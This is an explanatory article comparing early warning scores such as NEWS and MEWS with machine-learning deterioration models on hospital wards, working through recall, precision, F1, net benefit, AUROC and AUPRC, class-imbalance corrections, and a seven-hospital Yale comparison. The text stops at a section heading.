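# Predicting deterioration on hospital wards: how models built on electronic health records compare with early warning scores

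## Ward deterioration, early warning scores and the models that compete with them

Clinical deterioration is the worsening of a patient on a general hospital ward, which studies usually record as a move to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death within a set time. Nurses look for it by measuring vital signs at intervals: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Many hospitals convert these measurements into points and add them up to get an early warning score, which staff can calculate by hand. If the score is above a set threshold, someone must come and see the patient. Since about 2010 researchers have also built deterioration models, which use statistics or machine learning to estimate a patient's risk from the electronic health record.

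Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, report that 3 to 5 per cent of patients outside intensive care deteriorate, roughly one patient for every full ward of 30. The rate depends on how deterioration is defined. In their data, 13.9 per cent of Californian patients and 9.7 per cent of Illinois patients died or went to intensive care, but about 100,000 of the 1.5 million patients went there from the emergency department. If all of those counted towards the outcome, leaving them out lowers the rate to about 5 per cent.

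These patients' vital signs are often abnormal around 24 hours before the transfer or death, according to Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. Staff can miss the signs because a patient who seems stable may go 12 hours between measurements, or because each reading is only slightly off and nothing stands out until someone adds them up. Some patients have a permanently high breathing rate, and staff who get repeated alarms about them start to discount alarms in general. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) cites a review of incidents in which staff had failed to recognise deterioration and had also failed to call anyone senior enough.

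An early warning score is one part of a rapid response system, in which an alert brings staff with critical-care skills to the bedside. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out who must do what. At 5 points, the nurse immediately informs the patient's medical team, asks for an urgent assessment and repeats the observations at least hourly. At 7, the nurse calls a more senior doctor and a team that can manage a failing airway, monitoring becomes continuous, and the team considers moving the patient to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. British hospitals tend to call this team critical care outreach, while American hospitals tend to call it a rapid response team. Its members examine the patient, look for a cause, start treatment such as oxygen, fluids or antibiotics, and decide whether the patient can safely stay on the ward.

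### How NEWS works

The 2020 review *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* dates the first early warning score to 1997. British hospitals then adopted many versions, often with local changes, so nurses and doctors who changed hospital had to learn a new one. The Royal College of Physicians launched the National Early Warning Score, NEWS, in 2012 to replace them with a single score. Its 2017 revision, NEWS2, is still current. A nurse gives each measurement 0 to 3 points according to how far it is from normal, and adds 2 if the patient is on supplemental oxygen.

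| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | ≤8 or ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | ≥96 | 94–95 | 92–93 | ≤91 |
| Breathing air or oxygen | air | | oxygen | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | ≤90 or ≥220 |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | ≤40 or ≥131 |
| Consciousness | alert | | | newly confused, or not fully awake |
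| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | ≤35.0 |

An alert patient breathing room air might have a breathing rate of 22 a minute, an oxygen saturation of 95 per cent, a systolic pressure of 118, a pulse of 95 and a temperature of 38.4 °C. The breathing rate scores 2, the saturation, pulse and temperature score 1 each, and the rest score 0. The total of 5 usually triggers an urgent review, although no single reading is extreme. If the pulse were 90, the total would be 4, and the College's minimum response would be an assessment by a nurse and observations every four to six hours.

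The working group set the NEWS weights by adjusting those in existing scores on clinical opinion, rather than by fitting a statistical model. Members of the group then tested NEWS on 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 acute medical admissions to one British hospital. It was better than 33 other scores at separating patients who died, had a cardiac arrest or had an unplanned intensive care admission within 24 hours from those who did not. This is a strong result, but the designers tested their own score and used a single hospital.

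### MEWS, NEWS2 and why NEWS is the usual comparator

The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) is older than NEWS and uses five measurements. It omits oxygen saturation, which Subbe, Kruger and colleagues thought misleading unless one also knows how much oxygen the patient is getting (*Validation of a modified Early Warning Score in medical admissions*, 2001). Its bands also differ, with no points for a pulse up to 100 or a temperature up to 38.4°C. The patient who scores 5 on NEWS therefore scores only 2 on MEWS, all for breathing rate, which is below the MEWS threshold of 5.

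Subbe and colleagues followed 673 emergency admissions to a Welsh hospital. Of the patients whose highest score was 5 or more, 30 per cent died, had a cardiac arrest or went to a high-dependency or intensive care unit, compared with 7.9 per cent of those who never scored above 2. Adding points for age raised the AUROC on admission from 0.67 to 0.72. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it.

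NEWS2 keeps the NEWS points for most patients but makes three relevant changes. The first concerns people, mostly with chronic lung disease, who retain carbon dioxide and can be harmed by too much oxygen, so doctors aim for a saturation of 88 to 92 per cent. On NEWS, such a patient at 90 per cent on oxygen scored 5 for saturation and oxygen use combined, which could tempt staff to turn the oxygen up. NEWS2 has a separate saturation scale for these patients, and the same patient now scores 2. Second, new confusion, which NEWS did not count, scores 3. Third, a single reading worth 3 points is no longer treated the same as a total of 5, because an analysis had found that doing so would raise workload by 40 per cent and catch only 3 per cent more adverse outcomes. The Royal College of Physicians' *The National Early Warning Score* points out in its advice on COVID-19 that NEWS2 still records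 oxygen only as yes or no, so a patient whose need for it climbs steeply may gain no points.

NEWS became the standard comparison for new models largely because it performs best among the simple scores. In the widest test, Liu and colleagues used 1,487,263 admissions to 28 hospitals, 22 in California and 6 in Illinois, to compare NEWS and MEWS with Between the Flags, an Australian set of danger limits for single vital signs, and with qSOFA and SIRS, two short checklists that hospitals use for patients with infections. They counted each patient once, using the highest score reached before the outcome.

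| Score | AUROC for death in hospital, California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| MEWS | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| qSOFA | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SIRS | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Between the Flags | 0.73 | 0.74 |

NEWS also beat qSOFA and SIRS among patients with suspected infection. A NEWS threshold of 6 flagged 36 to 37 per cent of all patients, including 87 to 89 per cent of those who died. SIRS at its usual threshold flagged half of all patients but slightly fewer of those who died. On those figures, about 7 in every 100 flagged patients in California died.

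That flag rate is far higher than the College's estimate that about 5 per cent of patients in an acute medical unit will score 5 or more, mostly because the two are counted differently. The College's figure is based on the spread of scores over single sets of observations. The American study counted patients as flagged if they had even one high score during their stay, and a patient who spends a week in hospital has dozens of sets of observations.

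The ranking was less clear for the broader outcome of death or transfer to intensive care. NEWS and MEWS performed about equally, and both predicted this outcome poorly in patients without suspected infection, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.67. Liu and colleagues excluded machine-learning models, saying that many hospitals could not run them, but they cited the scores' poor performance as a reason to try such models and proposed NEWS or MEWS as the baseline.

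### What a deterioration model adds

A score that a nurse adds up at the bedside has to be short. The designers of NEWS considered including age but left it out because they were not convinced that adding an arbitrary number of points for it was necessary. They also gave no points for existing illnesses. Automated algorithms can use more variables. *Algorithms for Prediction of Clinical Deterioration on the General Wards* (Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 of them, of which 13 combined vital signs with patient characteristics such as age and 10 combined them with laboratory results.

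A fairly typical model, built by Joshi and colleagues for a hospital in Wigan, in north-west England, uses blood tests, a frailty score and, for each vital sign, the current value and the lowest, highest and change over the past 12 hours. The change matters because NEWS gives 2 points for a breathing rate of 22, whether the patient's rate was 14 that morning or has been 22 for a week. Developers can also use what nurses record. Plummer, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2*, plan to test nursing concern, urine output and pain scores as extra inputs in Newcastle.

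Models can't use everything in a health record. Joshi and colleagues left out diagnoses because hospital coders assign them after discharge, so a model trained on them would perform well on past records but lack that information on a live ward. Missing results also need careful handling. For one heart-strain test, 92 per cent of values were absent, mostly because doctors had seen no reason to order it, and the developers filled the gaps with a normal value.

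Logistic regression is the commonest way to turn such inputs into a risk. Each input gets a weight, and the program adds up the weighted inputs and a constant to give a number *z*:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The second line converts any *z* into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented weights, that the constant is −4.6. A patient with nothing abnormal then has a risk of 1 per cent. If a fast breathing rate adds 1.1, the risk rises to 2.9 per cent, and if a raised blood lactate adds another 0.7, it rises to 5.7 per cent. Training finds the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. The result resembles a points score such as NEWS, except that the weights come from data, the inputs need not fall into bands, and the output is a probability that one can check against what happens.

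Gradient-boosted trees allow an input's contribution to vary. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the breathing rate is above 24 and, if so, whether the patient is over 70. Each path ends in a small adjustment to *z*. The program fits one small tree, fits the next to the errors that remain, and repeats this perhaps hundreds of times. The final *z* is the sum of all the adjustments, and the same formula converts it into a risk. Because the questions come one after another, a pulse of 95 can count for more in an old patient with failing kidneys than in a young one with a fever. However, nobody can read the model's reasoning off a chart, and with enough trees the model will fit chance patterns in one hospital's data unless the developers hold some data back and stop adding trees in time.

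Both methods need examples with known outcomes, which developers make by dividing each stay into blocks of time. If a patient goes to intensive care 100 hours after admission and the model produces a risk every eight hours, the stay becomes 13 rows, at hours 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 96. Each row holds only what the record contained at that moment, with the latest value carried forward where nobody has taken a new one. Developers then label each row by what happened next. For a model that predicts deterioration within 24 hours, the rows at hours 80, 88 and 96 get a 1 and the ten earlier rows get a 0.

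This makes a rare event much rarer. Suppose 4 of 100 patients follow that course and the other 96 go home after five days, with 15 rows each. Four per cent of the patients deteriorate, but only 12 of the 1,492 rows, or 0.8 per cent, are labelled 1. Statisticians call this class imbalance, and it affects some performance measures far more than others.

### The parts of a comparison

Claims that a model beats NEWS depend on methodological choices that earlier studies often made badly or did not report. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 studies that developed or tested early warning scores and rated every one at high risk of bias. The studies most often handled missing data by discarding incomplete records. A quarter of those that tested a score on new patients had fewer than 35 patients with the event,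 although the recommended minimum is 100. Only about one in six of these studies checked calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, and none calculated net benefit, which weighs true alarms against false ones. The older literature therefore supports the broad claim that vital signs can warn of deterioration, but it is weak evidence of how well any particular score performs.

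Studies differ in which patients they include. Patients in emergency departments, surgical wards and medical wards deteriorate at different rates, and only some studies include people receiving end-of-life care, whose deaths staff are not trying to prevent. Of the 84 studies that tested a score on new patients, 33 did not report basic facts such as average age or the number of events.

Studies also differ in which scores they evaluate. They can assess every score a patient receives (the observation level) or each stay once, usually by its highest score (the encounter level). Gerry and colleagues found that 55 of the 84 studies used a single set of observations per patient, most often the first one recorded. The first set shows how well a score sorts patients on arrival, but not how well it detects deterioration later in the stay.

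A score or model may predict death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or a combination of these. Deaths are easy to count, but some are expected, and transfers depend partly on free beds and doctors' habits. The algorithms in Peelen's review predicted outcomes 2 to 48 hours ahead. Gerry and colleagues recommend predicting an outcome that treatment can prevent, within a window of a few days at most. The studies they reviewed most often predicted death at any point in the hospital stay, which fits that advice poorly.

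The threshold determines how many alarms staff receive. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one or two, so a model can have a higher AUROC than an early warning score and still offer little advantage at the threshold in use. A fair comparison therefore holds something equal between the methods, for example by counting the deteriorations each one catches at the same number of alarms.

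Finally, the comparison depends on which early warning score the model is tested against. The feverish patient above scores 2 on MEWS and 5 on NEWS, so beating MEWS is an easier test. The version and threshold of NEWS also matter, as does its timing, because a program that recalculates risk whenever a blood result arrives has more chances to raise an alarm than a score that changes only when a nurse takes new observations.

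## Recall, precision, F1, G-mean and the other measures, on one set of numbers

Most measures of an early warning score are calculated from one small table, which sorts observations by whether the score raised an alert and whether the patient then deteriorated. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) gives enough figures to fill in that table for six scores at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. An observation is a patient's score at one moment, and it precedes an event if the patient dies on the ward or moves from there to intensive care within 24 hours. The share of observations that precede an event is the share that a score flags, multiplied by its precision and divided by its recall. This comes to about 1.1 per cent for each of the six scores.

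Out of 100,000 observations, then, about 1,100 precede an event and 98,900 do not. A NEWS threshold of 5 divides them like this:

| | Event within 24 hours | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS 5 or more | 567 true positives (TP) | 5,440 false positives (FP) | 6,007 |
| NEWS below 5 | 533 false negatives (FN) | 93,460 true negatives (TN) | 93,993 |
| Total | 1,100 | 98,900 | 100,000 |

The three basic measures are shares of a column or a row.

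recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 567 / 1,100 = 0.515

specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 93,460 / 98,900 = 0.945

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 567 / 6,007 = 0.094

Edelson and colleagues report a precision of 0.095. The counts in the table come from rounded percentages, so precision calculated from them can be off by up to half a percentage point. Dividing 1 by the precision gives the number of alerts staff must answer to find one real deterioration, here between 10 and 11.

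Accuracy, the share of observations that the score classifies correctly, is 94 per cent, but a score that never flagged anybody would be right 98.9 per cent of the time. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged observations with no event, is also misleadingly high. It lies between 99.1 and 99.5 per cent for every score and threshold that Edelson and colleagues tabulated.

F1 and G-mean each combine two of the basic measures into one number.

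F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. For NEWS at a threshold of 5, F1 is 0.16, although recall is above 0.5, and the G-mean is 0.70. The table below gives both measures for NEWS and two models built on electronic records: eCART, which uses gradient-boosted trees, and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the Epic record system.

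| Score and threshold | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Alerts per true one | F1 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART 94 | 0.522 | 0.972 | 0.173 | 5.8 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| NEWS 5 | 0.515 | 0.945 | 0.095 | 10.5 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Epic 41 | 0.507 | 0.915 | 0.063 | 15.9 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| eCART 97 | 0.425 | 0.984 | 0.233 | 4.3 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| NEWS 7 | 0.315 | 0.985 | 0.191 | 5.2 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
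| Epic 54 | 0.242 | 0.984 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

In the top three rows the thresholds give almost the same recall, so the methods differ mainly in false alerts. Epic's index raises about 8,400 false alerts per 100,000 observations and eCART about 2,800. Precision is nearly three times as high for eCART, and F1 more than twice as high. The G-mean rises only from 0.68 to 0.71 because it depends on specificity, which rises only from 0.915 to 0.972 even though eCART raises two-thirds fewer false alerts. A paper that reported only the G-mean would make these two systems look interchangeable, although the nurses answering the alerts would soon notice the difference.

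### Why F1 and G-mean can disagree

Raising eCART's threshold from 94 to 97 increases F1 from 0.26 to 0.30 and lowers the G-mean from 0.71 to 0.65. Both changes come from losing the alerts at scores of 94, 95 and 96. Per 100,000 observations, about 107 of these alerts are true and 1,187 are false, so each has about an 8 per cent chance of being right. Whether they are worth having depends on how many false alerts one will accept for each true one, and each measure has its own limit built into its formula.

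The denominator of F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) equals the number of alerts plus the number of events, so one more alert adds 1 to it. If that alert has a probability *p* of being right, it adds 2*p* to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises only if *p* is more than half the current F1. At an eCART threshold of 94, half of F1 is 13 per cent, which allows no more than about 7 false alerts for each extra true one. Only 8 per cent of the alerts in the band from 94 to 96 are right, so dropping that band improves F1.

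One more alert raises recall in proportion to *p* / TP and lowers specificity in proportion to (1 − *p*) / TN. With 574 true positives and about 96,100 true negatives, the product of the two, and so the G-mean, rises whenever *p* is above 0.6 per cent. That is about half the ward average risk of 1.1 per cent, and at that level staff answer about 167 false alerts for each extra deterioration they catch. The 8 per cent band is far above this threshold, so dropping it looks like a serious loss when measured by the G-mean.

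Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, behaves much like the G-mean. Extra alerts raise it as long as the share of them that are true exceeds the event rate, which on these wards would mean accepting up to 90 false alerts for each true one. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *AutoScore-Imbalance*, used balanced accuracy to judge a method for building simple bedside scores for rare events, reasoning that ordinary measures favour the majority class.

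No one who works on a ward set these exchange rates, and Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object to the measures on formal grounds in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They call a measure proper if, on average, no set of predictions can score better on it than the true probabilities. F1, accuracy, balanced accuracy and the other measures that depend on a single threshold are not proper at most thresholds a clinician would choose, though some are at particular values, such as 0.5 for accuracy or the event rate for balanced accuracy. To demonstrate the problem, they adjusted the predictions of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that they matched the observed rates more closely. All the strictly proper measures improved, while nearly all the single-threshold measures got worse.

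Of the 32 measures they reviewed, F1 was the only one that also failed their other test, that a measure should either describe statistical performance or explicitly weigh the consequences of mistakes. F1 ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which outcome is treated as the one to detect. Treating "no event" as that outcome raises the F1 of NEWS at 5 from 0.16 to 0.97 without changing any alert. Some studies report a weighted F1, which averages the two versions according to how common each class is, and for NEWS at 5 it is 0.96. Readers who see a very high F1 in a paper on a rare event should check which version it is.

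When the thresholds give equal recall, as in the top three rows of the table, F1 ranks the methods exactly as precision does, so it does little harm but adds nothing. If recall differs, the F1 ranking depends on a trade-off between precision and recall that varies with the model.

### Net benefit

Net benefit has an exchange rate too, but the person doing the evaluation has to choose it and state it. The choice takes the form of a threshold probability *t*, the lowest risk at which an alert is worth answering. If *t* is 10 per cent, staff are willing to answer ten alerts to find one deterioration, which means nine false alerts for each true one. Over *N* observations,

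net benefit = TP / *N* − (FP / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

At 10 per cent the last factor is 1/9, so each false alert subtracts a ninth of a true one. Per 100,000 observations, eCART at 94 gives 574 true alerts and 2,769 false ones. The false alerts subtract 308, which leaves 266, or a net benefit of +0.0027. NEWS at 5 gives 567 true alerts and 5,440 false ones, which subtract 604, so its net benefit is slightly below zero. A system that flags nobody has a net benefit of exactly zero, so at this weighting a ward would do marginally better with no alerts than with alerts at NEWS 5.

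| Score and threshold | Net benefit, 9 false alerts per true one (*t* = 10%) | Net benefit, 19 false alerts per true one (*t* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| eCART 94 | +0.0027 | +0.0043 |
| eCART 97 | +0.0029 | +0.0038 |
| NEWS 5 | −0.0004 | +0.0028 |
| NEWS 7 | +0.0018 | +0.0027 |
| Epic 41 | −0.0038 | +0.0012 |
| Epic 54 | +0.0009 | +0.0018 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everybody | −0.0989 | −0.0411 |

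The values are small because net benefit cannot exceed the event rate, here 0.011. Net benefit is positive exactly when precision is higher than *t*. NEWS at 5 has a precision of 9.5 per cent, just below *t*, so its net benefit is negative.

The choice has a large effect on the results, as the second column shows. A hospital that accepts 19 false alerts per true one gains from every threshold in the table. It should prefer eCART at 94 to eCART at 97, because the additional alerts are right 8 per cent of the time and the hospital needs only 5 per cent. Van Calster and colleagues advise calculating net benefit across the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable and plotting it as a decision curve. For the ovarian tumour model, discussions with clinicians from several countries gave a range of 5 to 40 per cent. Edelson and colleagues did not ask clinicians for a range, so the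 5 and 10 per cent used here are only illustrations.

The calculation also makes two simplifications. Strictly, the model should flag a patient when its own predicted risk reaches *t*, and NEWS produces points rather than risks. The table uses each published threshold unchanged and applies the same exchange rate to all of them. It also counts every false alert equally, although a second alert on a patient whom the team saw an hour ago is probably less of a burden than the first.

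### AUROC, AUPRC and rare events

Unlike the measures so far, the AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. In the Yale data, the AUROC was 0.895 for eCART, 0.829 for NEWS and 0.808 for Epic's index.

Many researchers distrust this number when events are rare. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, made the case for hospital wards (the C-statistic is another name for the AUROC). Recall and specificity each describe one column of the table, so neither they nor the AUROC depend on how common the event is. Precision does. If *r* is the event rate,

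precision = recall × *r* / (recall × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*))

They take a rate of 2 deteriorations per 100 patient-days and a test with 99 per cent recall. If specificity is 99 per cent, about two alerts in three are correct. If it is 96 per cent, about one in three is. That drop in specificity looks small on a ROC curve, but it gives staff four times as many false alerts. The AUROC also averages over thresholds that no hospital could use, because they would flag half the ward. In a made-up comparison of two scores at a workable threshold, one alert in nine was correct for the score with an AUROC of 0.93. For the score with an AUROC of 0.88, one in three was correct, with somewhat lower recall.

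A common remedy is the AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in 2015 that this curve is more informative than the ROC curve on imbalanced data, and the advice is now routine. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), for example, repeat it in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* when they explain their choice of measures. Romero-Brufau and colleagues make the same complaint about the AUROC, but they recommend reporting recall at each usable threshold together with precision, the number of alerts per true alert, or the number of alerts per day. They do not propose the AUPRC, F1 or the G-mean. The G-mean would not meet their objection, because it also ignores the event rate.

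McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the remedy. Their main theorem expresses both areas as averages over the events. If the threshold is set at each event's score in turn, the AUROC is the average specificity and the AUPRC is the average precision. Ignoring ties, an event that scores 7 on NEWS contributes about 0.985 to the first average and 0.19 to the second, while an event that scores 5 contributes 0.945 and 0.095. Because precision depends on the event rate, so does the AUPRC. A score that ranks patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on any ward, but an AUPRC of about 0.011 on these wards and 0.05 on a ward where events are five times as common. An AUPRC from one hospital therefore cannot be compared with an AUPRC from another.

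The AUROC and AUPRC also give different weight to ranking mistakes. Suppose a model ranks a non-event just above an event, and the developers correct the mistake. The AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the mistake was in the ranking, but the AUPRC rises much more if it was near the top. If the two observations were at ranks 1 and 2, precision at the event goes from 1/2 to 1. If they were at ranks 1,000 and 1,001, and the event was the 200th event from the top, precision goes from 200/1,001 to 200/1,000, a gain about 2,500 times smaller. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on which mistakes matter in use, not on class imbalance alone. Where missing an event would do great harm, the low-scoring events matter most, and the AUPRC gives them the least weight.

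They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can be unfair. It tends to favour a group of patients with many more events than another, because that group's members fill the top of the ranking. In a simulation with event rates of 5 and 1 per cent, repeatedly picking the change that most improved the AUPRC helped the high-rate group and, in the more realistic version, worsened the ranking within the low-rate group. Picking by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. On four real datasets, the effect appeared where the groups' event rates differed a lot, and the results were mixed where they differed less. In a hospital, this would disadvantage patients who seldom deteriorate, such as young people recovering from routine surgery.

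Van Calster and colleagues go further and reject the claim that the AUROC is misleading. It measures how well a model ranks patients, and in their view critics blame it for not measuring something else. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. They allow recall, specificity and precision as extra description.

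The critics are right that the AUROC leaves out what ward staff most need to know. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues quantify this gap.

*Partial VOROS* (2026) cites a survey of South Korean critical care physicians in which the median respondent wanted a precision of at least 28.5 per cent. At an event rate of 1.1 per cent, that requires a recall about 36 times the false positive rate. A threshold with a false positive rate above 2.8 per cent can't meet this requirement even if it catches every event, so about 97 per cent of the ROC curve's horizontal axis is irrelevant to a hospital that wants this precision. None of the six thresholds in the table reaches it, and eCART at 97 comes closest with 23.3 per cent. The physicians may have been thinking of alerts per patient rather than per observation, which would make the target easier to reach.

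### Balanced test sets

Some researchers test a model on equal numbers of events and non-events, by discarding most of the non-events or by matching each patient who had a cardiac arrest with one who did not. If they discard at random, recall and specificity stay the same on average, but precision and F1 rise. With 1,100 events and 1,100 non-events, NEWS at 5 still gives 567 true alerts but only about 60 false ones, so its precision rises from 0.095 to 0.90 and its F1 from 0.16 to 0.66.

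The balanced set also hides the differences between methods. F1 becomes 0.67 for eCART at 94 and 0.64 for Epic at 41, compared with 0.26 and 0.11 at the real event rate. A rule that flagged every observation would get 0.67, which is better than NEWS. *Development of early prediction model of in-hospital cardiac arrest* reports a model that comes close to this, with an F1 of 0.67, a recall of 0.99 and an accuracy of only 0.51 on its training data. Those figures imply that about half the records came from cardiac arrests and that the model flagged about 97 per cent of them all. The paper's F1 values match its other figures only if the column headed "specificity" is read as precision.

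Matched studies need the same care. Suppose a study with equal numbers of cases and controls finds a recall of 95 per cent and a specificity of 50 per cent. Precision within the study is 66 per cent. With the formula above and an event rate of 1.1 per cent, it falls to 2 per cent, or about 48 alerts for each true one. Cardiac arrests alone are rarer than 1.1 per cent, so precision for them would be lower still. Matching can also affect the AUROC. If the controls are the same age as the patients who arrested, age cannot help the model to tell them apart, although it might on a real ward.

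### Balancing the training data

Balancing the training data is legitimate, provided that the test data keep their natural event rate. Developers do it because an algorithm that minimises total error can reach a low error by concentrating on the 99 per cent of rows without an event. They can discard non-events at random (undersampling), duplicate events (oversampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial events by interpolating between similar real ones. Yuan and colleagues tried all three on the training data for their bedside score and left the test set at 1 per cent deaths. The AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.786, but the test set contained only 80 deaths and the confidence intervals overlapped.

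Balancing worsens calibration. Undersampling the Yale observations to equal numbers would keep about one non-event in 90, which multiplies the odds of an event in the training data by 90. A patient whose true risk is 1.1 per cent then gets a prediction of 50 per cent, and one whose true risk is 10 per cent gets 91 per cent. The order of the patients does not change, so the AUROC need not fall. But a hospital that set its alarm at a predicted risk of 10 per cent would flag everyone with a true risk above about 0.12 per cent. For logistic regression, this can in principle be corrected simply by subtracting 4.5, the natural logarithm of 90, from the constant *b*₀.

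*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which compared these methods on five datasets with tree-based models, found that such a correction worked for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the events look like as well as how common they are. SMOTE did little damage, but the damage from undersampling grew steeply with imbalance. At 70 non-events per event, this was mainly because too few rows remained to learn from. The Yale data have more than 70 non-events per event.

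Balancing might still be worthwhile if it improved the ranking of patients, but the evidence mostly suggests that it doesn't. In the simulations of *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, logistic regression models trained on balanced data strongly overestimated risk and had no higher AUROC. Their better balance of recall and specificity could be achieved more simply by lowering the threshold of the original model. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) then tested balancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several kinds of model, leaving the test data unchanged. Compared with training on the original data, the AUROC changed by −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE, and calibration generally got worse. The practice may persist partly because few studies check calibration. *SMOTE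 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies and found no calibration measure in any of them.

Chen and colleagues found that correcting for class imbalance slightly raised the F1 of some complex models. On intensive care records in which about 1 patient in 15 died, every correction lowered the F1 of plain logistic regression, and undersampling took it from 0.68 to 0.50. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, F1 rose from 0.755 to 0.770 when the deaths were given more weight in training and to 0.764 with oversampling, but fell to 0.65 with SMOTE. The study did not measure calibration. Its inputs also included length of stay, which is known only once the patient has left the unit, so the task was easier than forecasting.

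Brima and Atemkeng (2025), in *Robustness and Scalability Of Machine Learning for Imbalanced Clinical Data*, compared three ways of weighting rare classes against no weighting, using emergency department and intensive care records. Unweighted models often did as well as weighted ones and sometimes better, and XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree method, was the most robust as imbalance grew. They judged the models by weighted F1, and many of their tasks had several possible outcomes, such as discharge diagnosis. Neither these results nor those of Chen and colleagues come from ordinary wards, where events are several times rarer than deaths in intensive care.

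## Yale New Haven: six scores on the same patients

Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system in Connecticut, had long used the Rothman Index, a commercial model, to warn staff when ward patients might be deteriorating. The Yale Daily News reported that inconsistent staff responses to its alerts had raised doubts about the index's usefulness. Yale University had registered a trial that combined the index with set response protocols, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Assessing Efficacy of the Rothman Index* lists the trial as withdrawn. Epic, which supplies the hospitals' electronic records, was offering its own Deterioration Index at no extra cost.

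Edelson and colleagues compared how well both products, eCART and three simple scores (MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2) predicted deterioration. They used 362,926 consecutive adult stays on medical and surgical wards between March 2019 and November 2023. The stays were at seven hospitals: two large academic centres, three community teaching hospitals and two non-teaching hospitals. In 16,693 stays, or 4.6 per cent, the patient died on a ward or moved directly from a ward to intensive care.

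The Rothman Index draws on 26 vital signs, blood results and nursing assessments. According to the critical-care blog EMCrit, the software rates how abnormal each one is on a common scale and adds up the results. The total is subtracted from 100, so a lower score means a sicker patient, and the minimum is −91 (Fitzpatrick, Guck and Van de Louw, 2018, *Impact of Rothman index on delay of ICU transfer*). EMCrit calls the index a blunt instrument because, despite its longer list of inputs, it sums separate abnormalities as NEWS does.

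eCART has 97 inputs. Two of those that count most are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, which none of the other five scores uses. Edelson and colleagues think such trends reduce false alarms in patients whose readings are always abnormal, for example because of long-standing kidney failure.

### The AUROCs and their spread

| Score | All seven hospitals | Lowest hospital | Highest hospital |
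|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 0.866 | 0.931 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 0.784 | 0.870 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 0.727 | 0.856 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 0.720 | 0.806 |

eCART came first in every hospital, ahead of NEWS by between 0.054 and 0.085. The order of NEWS, NEWS2 and the Rothman Index means little, because the three are almost level. The Rothman Index beat NEWS in three hospitals, tied with it in one and lost in three. Epic's index was behind NEWS everywhere, by 0.01 to 0.03 in six hospitals and by 0.057 in the seventh, which had the oldest patients. (The paper's summary gives 0.831 for NEWS, which is the NEWS2 figure, and some press reports repeat it.)

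All six scores did best at the same hospital and second best at the same other hospital. These two hospitals had the most deaths relative to transfers, with 689 deaths and 436 transfers at the first and 1,751 deaths and 2,104 transfers at the second. Edelson and colleagues found that AUROCs were generally highest for death within 12 hours and lowest for death or transfer within 48 hours. Any score will therefore tend to look better at a hospital where more of the events are deaths. The choice of outcome also affects how the scores rank, since the Rothman Index moved up to second place when only deaths counted.

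### Matching the thresholds

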